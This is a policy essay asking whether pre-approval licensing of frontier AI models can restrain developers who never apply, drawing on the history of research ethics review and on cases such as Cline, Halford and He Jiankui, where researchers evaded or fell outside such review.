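# Whether Pre-Approval Licensing Can Restrain Actors Who Never Apply

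## The objection and what it assumes

A pre-approval rule forbids an activity until a named body has permitted it. In the United States, a drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new medicine, and an aircraft maker needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before it sells a new type of plane. A university researcher who wants to run an experiment on people usually needs approval from a research ethics board first. Since 2023, senators, company heads and academics have proposed similar rules for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models.

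Critics of pre-approval have long objected that it binds only the people who apply. They argue that someone who means harm, or who doesn't care, will not apply, so a licensing office examines the wrong people.

### What counts as pre-approval

Several other arrangements resemble pre-approval but work differently. One is notification, a duty to tell an authority about an activity without having to wait for permission. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed such a duty. Developers of models above a certain size would confidentially tell a government office the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The office would not rule on whether the model was safe enough to build, but deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, as it would be for an unlicensed model under a licensing system.

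A voluntary commitment has no prohibition behind it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, told federal agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order denies that it authorizes any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". How voluntary this is depends on what happens to a company that declines, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's briefing, already calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the developer Anthropic, which took them out of public use. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners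 at the government's request, and in July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Adam Conner, a critic of the administration, argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing. He has a point about the effect, because a developer that expects punishment for refusing nearly has a duty to ask. But no published rule states what is forbidden, so nobody outside the government can say who is in violation.

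Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed blueprint for AI pre-approval, states that at the time any firm in the United States could train a model of any size at any level of risk, subject to some liability for negligence. Liability and criminal law cover everyone, whether or not they apply for a license, but they come after the harm and deter only people who expect to be found and have something to lose.

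A power to halt a model falls somewhere in between. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* describes a draft under which a federal judge could suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The model would be lawful until the judge acted, whereas pre-approval would prohibit it until the authority gave permission.

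A working pre-approval regime has four parts: a prohibition on the unapproved activity, a review that decides which applications to grant, a way to detect people who go ahead without approval, and a sanction for them. Only the review needs an applicant, though debate tends to focus on it. The prohibition and sanction in Senate bill S. 2938 of 2025 (text at congress.wiki) would apply even to a developer that had never contacted the government. A developer that deployed an advanced system without meeting the bill's duties would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 and still in committee, has all four parts. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorization to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them, a new federal department would monitor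 development and inspect models, and some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

For AI, the activity in question is often the training run, the computation that produces a model from data. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computer performs. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for a duty to report, and *Certified Safe* records that no model had passed it by August 2024. The House version of the superintelligence bill would start at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A threshold spares the regulator from looking at thousands of small models, but it also means that developers who stay below it may lawfully never apply.

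### The argument in four premises

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the complaint to AI in 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that requiring licenses is not enough because "malicious actors can simply ignore the licensing requirements and proceed with training AI models". Data centers could report customers who use a great deal of computing, but Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the necessary surveillance would become ever more draconian as training costs fell. They allowed that a compute threshold might be more feasible. But unless every capable actor complied voluntarily, they argued, enforcement would still take extraordinary government powers and would gain a few years at most. In the second half of the essay, they argue that licensing would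 concentrate the industry in a few companies and so worsen other risks, such as a security flaw shared by thousands of apps that run on the same model.

Written out as premises, the argument is this:

1. The regime acts only through decisions on applications.
2. The dangerous actors do not apply.
3. Nothing else in the regime reaches them.
4. The regime still burdens those who do apply.

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) distinguishes two conclusions that critics draw from these premises, that regulation of this kind may not help and that it could make things much worse. The claim that licensing does not help requires the first three premises, and the claim that it makes things worse requires all four.

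Read literally, the first premise already implies the third, since a regime that acts only on applications can't affect anyone who doesn't apply. It is more useful to read the first as a point about the review (a reviewer can refuse only what someone submits) and the third as a point about the prohibition, the detection and the sanction. The first is then close to a truism, and the objection depends mainly on the second and third.

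The second premise has to hold for dangerous actors in general, not only malicious ones. *Certified Safe* retells a case from 1937, when the American drug firm S.E. Massengill shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine for strep throat after its laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Massengill sold openly through doctors and would probably have applied for approval if the law had required it. The following year, Congress began requiring evidence of safety before sale. If much of the danger from AI comes from careless or hurried developers, the second premise fails for them, and licensing can help restrain them whatever malicious actors do.

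Some of the best evidence against the third premise comes from an opponent of AI licensing, Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he warns that free AI models make "pirate AI" possible, much as cheap equipment lets people broadcast without a license. But he also describes how the FCC hunts for unlicensed transmitters using vehicles with direction-finding gear, and how his agency shut down a station that was just a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The FCC was therefore able to enforce its licensing rules against an operator who had no license. A training run, unlike a radio transmitter, doesn't broadcast a signal that reveals its location. Salvador nonetheless rates unapproved training a "shallow" problem for a regulator, and reserves "deep" for the unapproved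 deployment of a model, for instance in secret within the firm that built it.

Hadfield and colleagues challenge the same premise on different grounds. They argue that once scrupulous developers have registered, a failure to register helps law enforcement identify who deserves its attention. This is true, but only if someone knows that the unregistered developer exists.

The first three premises establish at most that licensing is useless. If the fourth is also true, careful actors lose time and money while reckless ones lose nothing, which may shift the balance toward the reckless. The two halves of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay are consistent if law-abiding actors obey the rule and malicious ones don't, but they would conflict if everyone ignored it, because the rule then couldn't squeeze anyone out of a market. If the third premise is partly false and the rule does stop some dangerous actors,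 the burden on applicants is not enough to show that licensing makes things worse. Showing that would require weighing the burden against the harm prevented.

### Three ways of not applying

A non-applicant is anyone who could seek approval for an activity but does not, and the reasons vary widely. For example, three companies might not apply in a country that forbids training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more without a license. Marlow trains a model with a tenth of that amount. Pike trains one with twice the threshold, splits the work between several cloud accounts so that no single order looks large, and tells nobody. Dunmore planned a run as big as Pike's but dropped it after its board read the penalties and the list of tests.

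The licensing office has no application from any of them. Marlow is an out-of-scope actor, which may lawfully act without approval because the rule does not cover it. Pike is an evader, which the rule covers but which acts without approval anyway. Dunmore is an abstainer, which gives up the activity because of the rule. (If Marlow had first planned a larger run and cut it down to stay below the threshold, it would be an abstainer for the large run and out of scope for the small one.) A company that applies and then lies is in none of these groups. Volkswagen, for example, entered a review but cheated by putting devices in 11 million vehicles to lower their emissions during laboratory tests. Such deception is a serious weakness of reviews, but a separate problem from actors who never apply.

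The word "malicious" suggests Pike, but much of the critics' evidence is about Marlow. To show the low cost of training, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Falcon, then one of the most capable openly available language models, and estimate that a developer could train such a model for less than $1 million. A year later, no model of any kind had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so a license requirement set at that level would not have applied to Falcon's makers. Nor would it apply to most of Brookings' pirates. They would be using open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter them, and a license requirement for large training runs does not forbid that. The two cases need different remedies. A government that worries about Marlow can lower the threshold or regulate uses instead of training. Neither step does anything about Pike, whose case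 calls for better detection or heavier penalties.

Dunmore is the hardest of the three to see. If the model it gave up would have been dangerous, the rule worked as intended, but no refused application, prosecution or accident shows this. The licensing office's files cover applicants, and newspapers cover evaders who got caught or caused a disaster, so a historian reading either will miss Dunmore. Tallies from such records therefore make pre-approval look weaker against non-applicants than it is.

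Defenders of licensing may also be tempted to fill the gap in the record with as many averted catastrophes as they like. Some abstainers give up harmless or valuable projects, which is a drawback of the rule rather than a success. An honest estimate of the number of abstainers compares the amount of activity under the rule with the amount before it, or in similar places without it.

### None restrained, or too few

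On a strong reading, the objection is that pre-approval restrains no one who doesn't apply. A single case like Dunmore, or one radio station that was shut down, is enough to refute that. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite hold this view, since a policy that buys a few years has restrained somebody for that time.

The weak reading, that pre-approval restrains too few actors, deserves to be taken more seriously. How many it must restrain depends on how the harm arises. If ten groups would each attempt something dangerous, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe with no rule is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A rule that stops five of the groups reduces it to 41 percent, and one that stops nine reduces it to 10 percent. Such a rule is well worth having despite its gaps, unless the burden on everyone else is enormous. If each group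 instead has a nine-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping five leaves the risk at 99.999 percent, and stopping nine leaves it at 90 percent.

The weak reading is therefore most persuasive where any single evader would probably succeed, or where cheap training keeps increasing the number of groups. It is much less persuasive where most attempts would fail anyway, or where each actor adds a little to the harm, as with stations that interfere with licensed broadcasts. The arithmetic also favors licensing by treating the ten groups as equally dangerous, since a rule deters the timid first. If the five groups it misses are the determined ones, they account for more than half of the danger.

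## How research ethics boards gained authority, and over whom

A research ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is a committee that reviews research on people before it begins. Governments brought researchers under these boards one group at a time and left some out, so a doctor who experimented without approval may have evaded a rule or may have worked where no rule required approval. The history of the boards therefore helps in judging the objection to pre-approval.

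### Codes that nobody enforced

In August 1947, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg gave its verdict on German physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The judges included ten conditions for permissible experiments, now known as the Nuremberg Code, beginning with the subject's voluntary consent. Schneider (2005), in *The Establishment of Institutional Review Boards in the U.S. Background History*, calls the Code's approach to enforcement naive. It had no force of law and made each experimenter responsible for judging whether a subject's consent was good enough. Riley (2011), in *Federal Funding and the Institutional Evolution of Federal Regulation of Biomedical Research*, finds that the Code had little immediate effect on researchers in the United States.

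The World Medical Association, an international group of physicians, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. Later versions call for an independent committee to review each study, but the declaration binds researchers only where a national law or regulator requires them to follow it.

Compulsory review in the United States began on a very small scale between these two codes. In 1953, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, opened a research hospital called the Clinical Center and required a committee of NIH scientists to review studies there. *Federal Protection for Human Research Subjects* (Williams, 2005) notes that scientists who took NIH money but worked elsewhere were not subject to this requirement. In the same year, the Secretary of Defense issued a top-secret memorandum requiring approval from the head of the relevant military service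 for research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare.

Most of the growth in research happened outside the Clinical Center. NIH grants to outside researchers rose from $4 million in 1947 to more than $100 million in 1957 (Schrag 2009, *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*).

### Review as a condition of grants

Two experiments that came to light in 1963 alarmed James Shannon, the NIH's director. In one, surgeons had implanted a chimpanzee's kidney in a patient who had consented, but no other scientists had reviewed the plan. In the other, a respected cancer researcher with NIH funding had injected live cancer cells into 22 patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn without telling them what the injections contained. Riley attributes the reform that followed to fear of liability.

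On February 8, 1966, the Public Health Service, the NIH's parent agency, announced that it would award grants for clinical research only if the applicant's institution arranged for a committee of the researcher's colleagues to review the plan first. The committee had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, how the researcher would obtain consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits.

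Under this policy, the Public Health Service acted as a gatekeeper, a third party whose cooperation an activity needs and who can refuse it to anyone without approval. The policy did not forbid any experiment, so a doctor with private money could carry on as before. Riley reports that the agency did not think it had authority over all research, so it only encouraged institutions to apply the policy to the rest of their work.

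Many institutions had review boards before the 1966 requirement. The National Academies' *Regulatory History* describes a survey, published in 1973, of 300 institutions with biomedical boards, which found that 70 percent of the boards were older than the requirement. About a third of the boards had never changed or rejected a project, so counting the early boards overstates how much they restrained researchers.

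In 1971, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the parent of the Public Health Service, extended the review requirement to all research it sponsored. It turned the policy into regulations in May 1974. A few weeks later, Congress passed the National Research Act, which gave review a basis in statute but still required boards only at institutions with Public Health Service grants.

### Where the abuses came from

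Most of the researchers involved in the scandals that led to these rules were people a review rule could easily reach. This is evidence against the objection's second premise, that the dangerous actors do not apply.

In 1966, Henry Beecher, an anesthesiologist at Harvard Medical School, published an article on unethical experiments in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He had collected 50 published examples and described 22 of them. In some, doctors withheld treatments they knew worked, such as antibiotics, and in others they exposed patients to risky procedures to study the body's responses. Riley notes that the experiments came from leading institutions, that nearly all lacked informed consent, and that major journals had published them anyway. Beecher blamed thoughtlessness and carelessness more than willful disregard for patients. Such researchers depended on grants, hospital posts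 and journals, and had little reason to hide from a committee. According to Schneider, Beecher proposed that journals examine consent and risk before agreeing to publish.

Beecher looked for examples in journals, so he could not find a private doctor who experimented on patients and published nothing. His cases show that respectable researchers did a good deal of serious harm, but not what share of the total harm they caused.

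The federal government itself ran the Tuskegee study. From 1932, Public Health Service researchers observed the effects of syphilis on 399 Black men in Alabama without treating them. Penicillin was widely available by the mid-1940s, but the study went on until 1972, when the reporter Jean Heller exposed it. The researchers led the men to believe they were being treated and, according to Schneider, sometimes intervened to stop other doctors from treating them. The Public Health Service had issued the 1966 policy itself, so no actor was easier for a federal rule to reach.

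Ethics review reached these researchers but did not stop them. The National Academies report that the Tuskegee study had apparently been through an ethics review. So had a study at Willowbrook, a New York institution for mentally disabled children, where researchers deliberately infected residents with hepatitis. The only part of the institution with places admitted children only if their parents consented to the study. Neither study ended until the press reported on it. The two cases suggest that a committee of colleagues may approve research it ought to refuse. This is a serious complaint about review, but it is separate from the complaint that the wrong people apply.

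### What an institution promises

An institution that wants federal money for research on people signs an assurance, a written promise to follow the regulations. In 2005, according to Williams, the institution used the assurance to designate a board, list its members with their qualifications and any ties to the institution, set out the board's procedures, and certify that the board had approved the research and would keep reviewing it. The board could approve a study, demand changes or reject it, and had to review each study again at least once a year.

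Federal officials leave most oversight to these local boards but can audit them, and the main penalty is the loss of funds. In 1999, the government temporarily halted federally funded research on people at Duke University because of poor documentation and recordkeeping. "It is fair to say that the scientific community noticed," Riley writes. Because such a penalty falls on the whole institution, a university has a reason to supervise all its researchers closely.

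Whether the promise had to cover research without federal money was disputed for decades. From 1974, the department held that an institution with any Public Health Service funds had to review all its research on people. In January 1981 the department, by then renamed Health and Human Services (HHS), reversed this position. Its lawyers had found no clear basis for that requirement in the National Research Act, and new regulations required review only for research the department conducted or supported. But within months Charles McCarthy, who ran its Office for Protection from Research Risks, announced model assurances that encouraged universities to apply the federal standards to unfunded research too. By 1985 most universities had signed one, according to an estimate that Schrag quotes.

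Accounts conflict on whether institutions with federal research money later had to agree to apply the federal rules to all their research. Riley says that every one did. *Research on Human Subjects* (2006), a report from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), quotes the form, which required institutions to name ethical principles that would guide all their research but did not require them to send all of it to a board. By 2006, 164 institutions, including Harvard, Princeton and the University of Chicago, had explicitly declined to extend the regulations to research without federal funding. The wording of the form and the number of refusals make the AAUP's account more convincing.

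Most universities reviewed unfunded research anyway. The AAUP suggests that they did so because the government had not made clear what alternative it would accept, and because administrators feared lawsuits. It was also awkward to argue that a person deserved less protection because of who was paying for the study. At the University of Chicago, nearly 80 percent of the projects that the social science board reviewed were privately funded, personally funded or unfunded.

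For decades, a condition on federal grants also restrained many researchers who had never applied for one, because their employers depended on federal money and extended their federal assurances to research without federal funding. Institutions with no federal research money had no assurance to sign. The 2018 revision of the regulations ended the practice of extending assurances in this way, although a university may still require review under its own policies.

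### How interviews came under review

Schrag shows how the same dependence brought historians, sociologists and anthropologists under rules designed for medicine. Dael Wolfle, who helped write the recommendation behind the 1966 policy, later insisted that the recommendation was not meant for surveys and questionnaires. Shannon disagreed because he thought a psychologist's questions about someone's sex life could cause more trouble than a needle. In December 1966, the Public Health Service announced that the policy covered the behavioral and social sciences. The anthropologist Margaret Mead objected that her field had no "subjects", only informants who worked with researchers in mutual trust.

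The department rushed its 1974 regulations because it feared that Congress would give the job to an independent agency. It had planned to negotiate rules suited to every kind of research but never did. A national commission created by the 1974 Act then proposed a definition of human subject that would cover anyone from whom a researcher obtained data by interacting with them. The commission's own survey of 2,039 projects had found only three in which a breach of confidentiality harmed or embarrassed a subject.

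University researchers fought back. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, joined them after its board forbade a colleague to interview Boston activists who were breaking the law in their campaign against school busing. The board feared that the interviews might be used against the activists. Pool and his allies won broad exemptions in the 1981 regulations, and the department said these exemptions would cover most social science.

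The exemptions did not last. In 1991, 16 federal agencies adopted a common version of the regulations, now known as the Common Rule. The drafting committee, which McCarthy chaired, had deleted 28 words that confined the review of interviews to sensitive topics such as drug use and sexual behavior, and had added possible damage to a person's "reputation" as a reason for review. In 1995, McCarthy's old office advised that researchers should not decide for themselves whether their work was exempt.

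In 1980, McCarthy defended review of the social sciences by arguing that the lack of documented abuses showed the policy was working. Schrag rightly objects that McCarthy was treating a correlation as a cause. What happened after the rules loosened is a better test. Schrag finds that nobody justified the later tightening by pointing to a wave of unethical studies after 1981. This suggests that reviewing interviews prevented little, but the evidence is weak because many universities kept reviewing them and few people were looking for harm.

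Schrag credits officials with a sincere concern for privacy but attributes much of the expansion to a bureaucracy's reluctance to give up authority. Whatever the motive, the rules expanded among people regulators could already reach. By the late 1990s, a historian might need permission to record a retired steelworker's memories because the university depended on federal money. A surgeon in private practice, who did not depend on it, could compare two operations on paying patients without asking anyone. The 2018 revision partly reversed the expansion by excluding oral history, journalism and biography from its definition of research.

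### The drug-approval route and what both routes miss

Companies that fund their own drug trials come under review by a second route, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence from trials on people before it approves a new drug for sale. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress required drug makers to show that their products worked and required researchers to obtain consent from people in drug trials. Doctors could skip consent if they judged it infeasible or contrary to the patient's interest. Regulations issued in 1980 and 1981 added detailed rules on consent and review boards for trials that support an application to market a product.

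These rules apply regardless of who funds the trial. A company that skipped review would risk spending years on a trial it could not use to win approval. By 2005, according to Williams, industry paid for an estimated 70 percent of clinical drug trials in the United States, so a funding condition alone would have missed much of the field. The FDA's control of the market also gave the Declaration of Helsinki some of the force it lacked on its own. The FDA then accepted data from a foreign trial outside its own system only if the trial had followed the Declaration or local law, whichever protected the subjects better.

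Companies can choose which board reviews their research. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, submitted a fictitious study to three boards. Two refused to approve it without more information, but the third, a commercial board that advertised its speed, approved it despite major gaps, Riley reports. So a company can satisfy the duty to apply without much scrutiny.

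Some research is covered by neither the rules for federally funded research nor the FDA's rules. Williams gives the example of a doctor who compares methods of plastic surgery without federal money and is not testing a product for the FDA. Neither set of rules requires consent or review in that case. Riley adds many surgical innovations, some new fertility treatments and much research on dietary supplements. Some federal funding also came without these requirements, since the Department of Labor and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reportedly sponsored research on people but had not adopted the Common Rule by 2005.

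Generally, nobody collects information on studies outside the rules, so the number of such studies is unknown. People in these studies still have some protection. A patient who did not consent to a procedure may be able to sue for battery or malpractice under state law, and a hospital or university may impose its own review.

Pre-approval does not cover the plastic surgeon, so his freedom to proceed is weak evidence of whether he would defy a rule that did. It is a mistake to count him among the people whom pre-approval was meant to restrain but didn't.

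### Laws that apply whoever pays

Maryland law has covered such doctors since 2002. It forbids anyone to conduct research on a human subject without following the federal regulations, whatever the source of funds, and the state's attorney general can ask a court to stop violations. If a surgeon in Baltimore runs the kind of study that needs a board's approval under the federal rules, he must now get that approval even if he pays for the study himself, and he would be evading the law if he went ahead without it.

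In 1989, a British government circular told each district health authority to appoint a committee to review research by its staff or on its premises, as a paper in the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical and Policy Issues in Research Involving Human Participants* (2001) explains. This gave the authorities control over access to public hospitals and their patients. Since 2004, British regulations have gone further by making it a criminal offense to start a clinical trial of a medicine without a favorable opinion from an ethics committee and authorization from the medicines regulator. The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation also requires ethical review and authorization before a trial of a medicine begins, but lets member states set the penalties.

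These laws apply equally to private companies and public universities, but they cover only some kinds of research. A law on medicine trials, for example, does not cover a comparison of two surgical techniques. Maryland's statute covers more kinds of research but applies only within the state.

Australia stayed closer to the American model. According to the same National Bioethics Advisory Commission volume, no statute created the country's ethics committees, but institutions could not receive public research money unless a committee had considered the proposal. When the main funder of nonmedical research adopted the same condition, the committees' work expanded from medicine to all research involving people.

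The contrast matters for the objection's third premise, that nothing else in the regime reaches those who do not apply. A funding condition does not bind a researcher who neither needs the money nor works for anyone who does. A prohibition makes the same researcher's conduct unlawful, although someone still has to discover it. The gaps in the American system therefore result largely from how Congress and the agencies defined its scope, and they are poor evidence that pre-approval itself can't bind an unwilling researcher.

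### Attempts to extend the American rule

Critics have repeatedly tried to widen these boundaries. In 1978, the national commission asked Congress to extend the rules to all research over which the federal government might have authority, but Congress never acted. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a presidential advisory body, recommended a single system for public and private research in 2001, and the Institute of Medicine made a similar recommendation the following year. Representative Diana DeGette introduced bills to extend the rules to private research in 2002 and 2003. A 2002 bill from Senator Edward Kennedy would have covered all research in the United States and let courts enforce the rules against researchers, sponsors and boards. None of the three bills became law.

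Riley thinks professional resistance probably explains these failures better than doubts about Congress's constitutional power. Scientists had shown their strength in 1974, when the NIH and many researchers attacked a plan for a permanent regulatory commission and Congress created a temporary, advisory one instead. HHS could not extend the rule on its own because it had no authority over research without federal funds. Even changes to the existing rule required agreement among many agencies, and the AAUP says reaching it had sometimes taken ten years.

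In a paper for the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, C. K. Gunsalus of the University of Illinois favored expanding federal authority step by step, to kinds of research with known risks, instead of covering all research at once. The experience of the social sciences supports her. A law that applied the Common Rule's broad definitions to every private citizen could have required approval for many harmless conversations.

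The last major attempt, in 2015, was narrower. The agencies proposed to cover clinical trials at any American institution that received federal money for research on people, even if the trial itself received none. The proposal would have left out surgeons in private practice, but it would have made a voluntary extension of the rules mandatory for hospitals and universities. The agencies dropped it from the final text of the 2018 revision, which they published in January 2017.

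## Researchers who did not submit to review

The extension that American agencies dropped in 2017 would still have left out companies that take no federal research money and sell no drugs. Other researchers have worked without approval by leaving the country, forging a certificate or opening for business without applying. The cases below illustrate these routes but can't show how common each is, because they don't include researchers who were never discovered.

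### Outside the rule

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what nearly 700,000 of its users saw. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another, then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published the result in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* recounts the enormous outcry that followed. Critics complained that users had agreed only to the site's standard terms of service, and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics.

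The Common Rule did not apply to Facebook, but Jeffrey Hancock, a co-author of its study, worked at Cornell University, which had a review board. According to a Cornell statement reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, he joined the initial discussions, analyzed the results and helped write the paper, but Facebook ran the experiment on its own and he never had access to the data. Because the company had done the part that involved the subjects, the board concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on people and that no review was necessary.

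The journal could still have refused the paper, since its own policy required authors to follow the Common Rule. Its editors published it anyway, then issued an expression of concern, which Retraction Watch quotes, but did not retract it. They noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule, but worried that its methods may not have been fully consistent with informed consent. Federal regulators could not punish Facebook for skipping the review because no federal rule required it.

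In October 2014, Facebook said an internal panel would examine its more sensitive research, but the law did not change. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014) reports the prevailing view that extending the law to all research on people would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce, particularly since most of the added studies carried little risk.

Facebook, like the plastic surgeon with no federal money, was outside the scope of the review rules, and it published its experiment under its own name. Other companies may have learned from the outcry that they can avoid trouble by not publishing, and a journal has no power over a company that doesn't want to publish.

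### Abroad before the board had answered

In May 1979 Martin Cline, who headed hematology at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his colleagues did apply to the university's board for permission to try gene therapy on people with inherited blood disorders. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes the 14-month struggle that followed. Cline resisted outside review because he feared that competitors would learn his ideas, and the board let him reject direct competitors as reviewers. All four experts it then consulted judged the experiment premature.

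In July 1980, while a UCLA board was still reviewing his proposal, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Jerusalem and a 16-year-old girl in Naples. He took cells from each patient, exposed them to recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have joined from different sources), irradiated part of the patient's bone marrow and returned the cells. The board rejected the proposal the day after the treatment in Naples ended.

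American rules still applied to Cline when he went abroad. UCLA had promised to apply the federal regulations to all its researchers' work on people, regardless of funding or location. Separate NIH guidelines covered experiments with recombinant molecules made with federal money. Cline did get permission from the Israeli hospital and both patients, but he deceived them by saying he would not use recombinant DNA.

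Rumors spread among blood researchers and reached a scientist at the NIH. The agency's bioethicist telephoned Cline, who denied having done the experiments. In September, Charles McCarthy's office wrote to UCLA, and in October the *Los Angeles Times* published the story. JTA's *Experiment in Genetic Engineering* reports that Israel's Health Ministry learned of the case from the newspaper, and that the ministry's acting director general defended the procedure as an attempt to cure a dangerously ill patient.

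The NIH penalized Cline. He resigned his chairmanship and lost several grants early, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to any application for NIH money and any proposal for research on people or with recombinant DNA. Cook-Deegan calls Cline's case the first documented violation of the human subjects rules. The NIH later extended its review of recombinant DNA to gene therapy in patients, and by December 1996 its committee had considered 149 proposals. Both of Cline's patients lived for more than a decade, but because of conventional treatments.

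The penalty worked because Cline needed grants, though it did nothing for the two patients. Reliance on federal money does not guarantee a penalty, however. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. They began by mistake, but a federal judge in a later patent case found that they knowingly continued after learning of the error. The department chair told the NIH's deputy director informally, and the two decided against formal disclosure. A reporter for *Science* revealed the violation that September, and the investigations ended without further action. The carrier turned out to be safe, and the NIH certified it a few months after the experiment.

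### Offshore with private money

William Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University, never sought approval from a review board. He was developing a herpes vaccine from a live, weakened virus. After a cancer diagnosis in 2011, he reasoned that the FDA's process would take years and that he might not live that long.

He first injected himself with the herpes vaccine. Between 2011 and 2014, he apparently injected at least 15 other people, some of them in Illinois hotel rooms. In 2012 he told one subject that the work conflicted with the law and asked for "strict confidentiality about all of this", according to a letter from HHS. He co-founded a company, Rational Vaccines, in 2015, and from April to August 2016 he gave the vaccine to 20 American and British volunteers at a house on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched ‘Rogue’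 Trial* reports that the volunteers' consent forms acknowledged he was flouting FDA rules.

Several sets of rules may have applied. The FDA had authority over the injections in Illinois. SIU had promised HHS that all its research on people would follow the federal regulations, whoever funded it, but it described the Caribbean trial as an outside activity of Halford's. The FDA said it had no jurisdiction over an offshore trial whose organizers did not seek its approval, although it claimed authority over the export of an unapproved vaccine. According to Inside Higher Ed, St Kitts said Halford should have asked it to vet a trial of a live virus, which he had not done.

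By then, Halford was open about the trial. He described it at a university technology event in October 2016 and submitted a paper to a journal, which rejected it because the data showed neither safety nor efficacy. The following April, SIU's medical school dean was an invited speaker at a press conference about a planned investment from a company run by Peter Thiel. The university shared in the vaccine's patent. Its board opened an investigation only in August 2017, two months after Halford died and after a reporter had asked about the trial. HHS also learned of the matter from a reporter.

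Some volunteers reported lasting symptoms, but without independent monitoring nobody can say whether the vaccine caused them. A web developer who felt ill after one dose said that Halford had dismissed his symptoms as a common cold.

Halford was dead and could not be sanctioned, so attention turned to the people around him. KFF Health News' *FDA Launches Criminal Investigation Into Unauthorized Herpes Vaccine Research* reported that the FDA had opened a criminal investigation into whether anyone at the university or the company had helped him. Three participants sued Rational Vaccines. The medical school, which received about $9 million a year in federal research money, halted its herpes research. But in 2022 HHS closed its own inquiry without imposing a penalty. The university's lawyers had argued that Halford acted secretly and outside his job. HHS did not necessarily agree, but it doubted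 that it could prove otherwise.

That reasoning exposes a weakness in relying on employers. An institution is easiest to hold responsible for research it knows about, so secrecy can protect the institution as well as the researcher. The FDA's control of the American market also did less to restrain the company than it might have, because investors put millions of dollars into Rational Vaccines after the trial, before it had to show the FDA anything.

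### A forged approval

He Jiankui, an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, edited the DNA of human embryos to try to make the resulting children resistant to HIV. China's rules plainly forbade this. The Library of Congress's *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) sets out the law at the time. Guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting genetically modified research embryos and required review by a committee at the researcher's institution. A 2016 rule required ethical review for all biomedical research on people. Under rules from 2001, only approved institutions could offer assisted reproduction, and they could not manipulate an embryo's genes for that purpose.

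The penalties were much weaker. The 2003 guidelines had none, and the 2001 rules capped fines for institutions at 30,000 yuan (about $4,300). The criminal code did not specifically make it a crime to create gene-edited babies.

According to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019), provincial investigators found that He Jiankui had raised his own money, assembled a private team and recruited eight couples using a fake ethical review certificate. The men had HIV, which barred them from assisted reproduction, so other people took blood tests in their place. The South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case* reports that the court that later tried him found he had also deceived the doctors who implanted the edited embryos. These are official findings, and the authorities had an interest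 in emphasizing He's deception over the system's failure to check. Still, He would have had no use for a forged certificate unless someone might ask to see it, so the people whose help he needed evidently knew that approval was required but did not verify the document with the committee.

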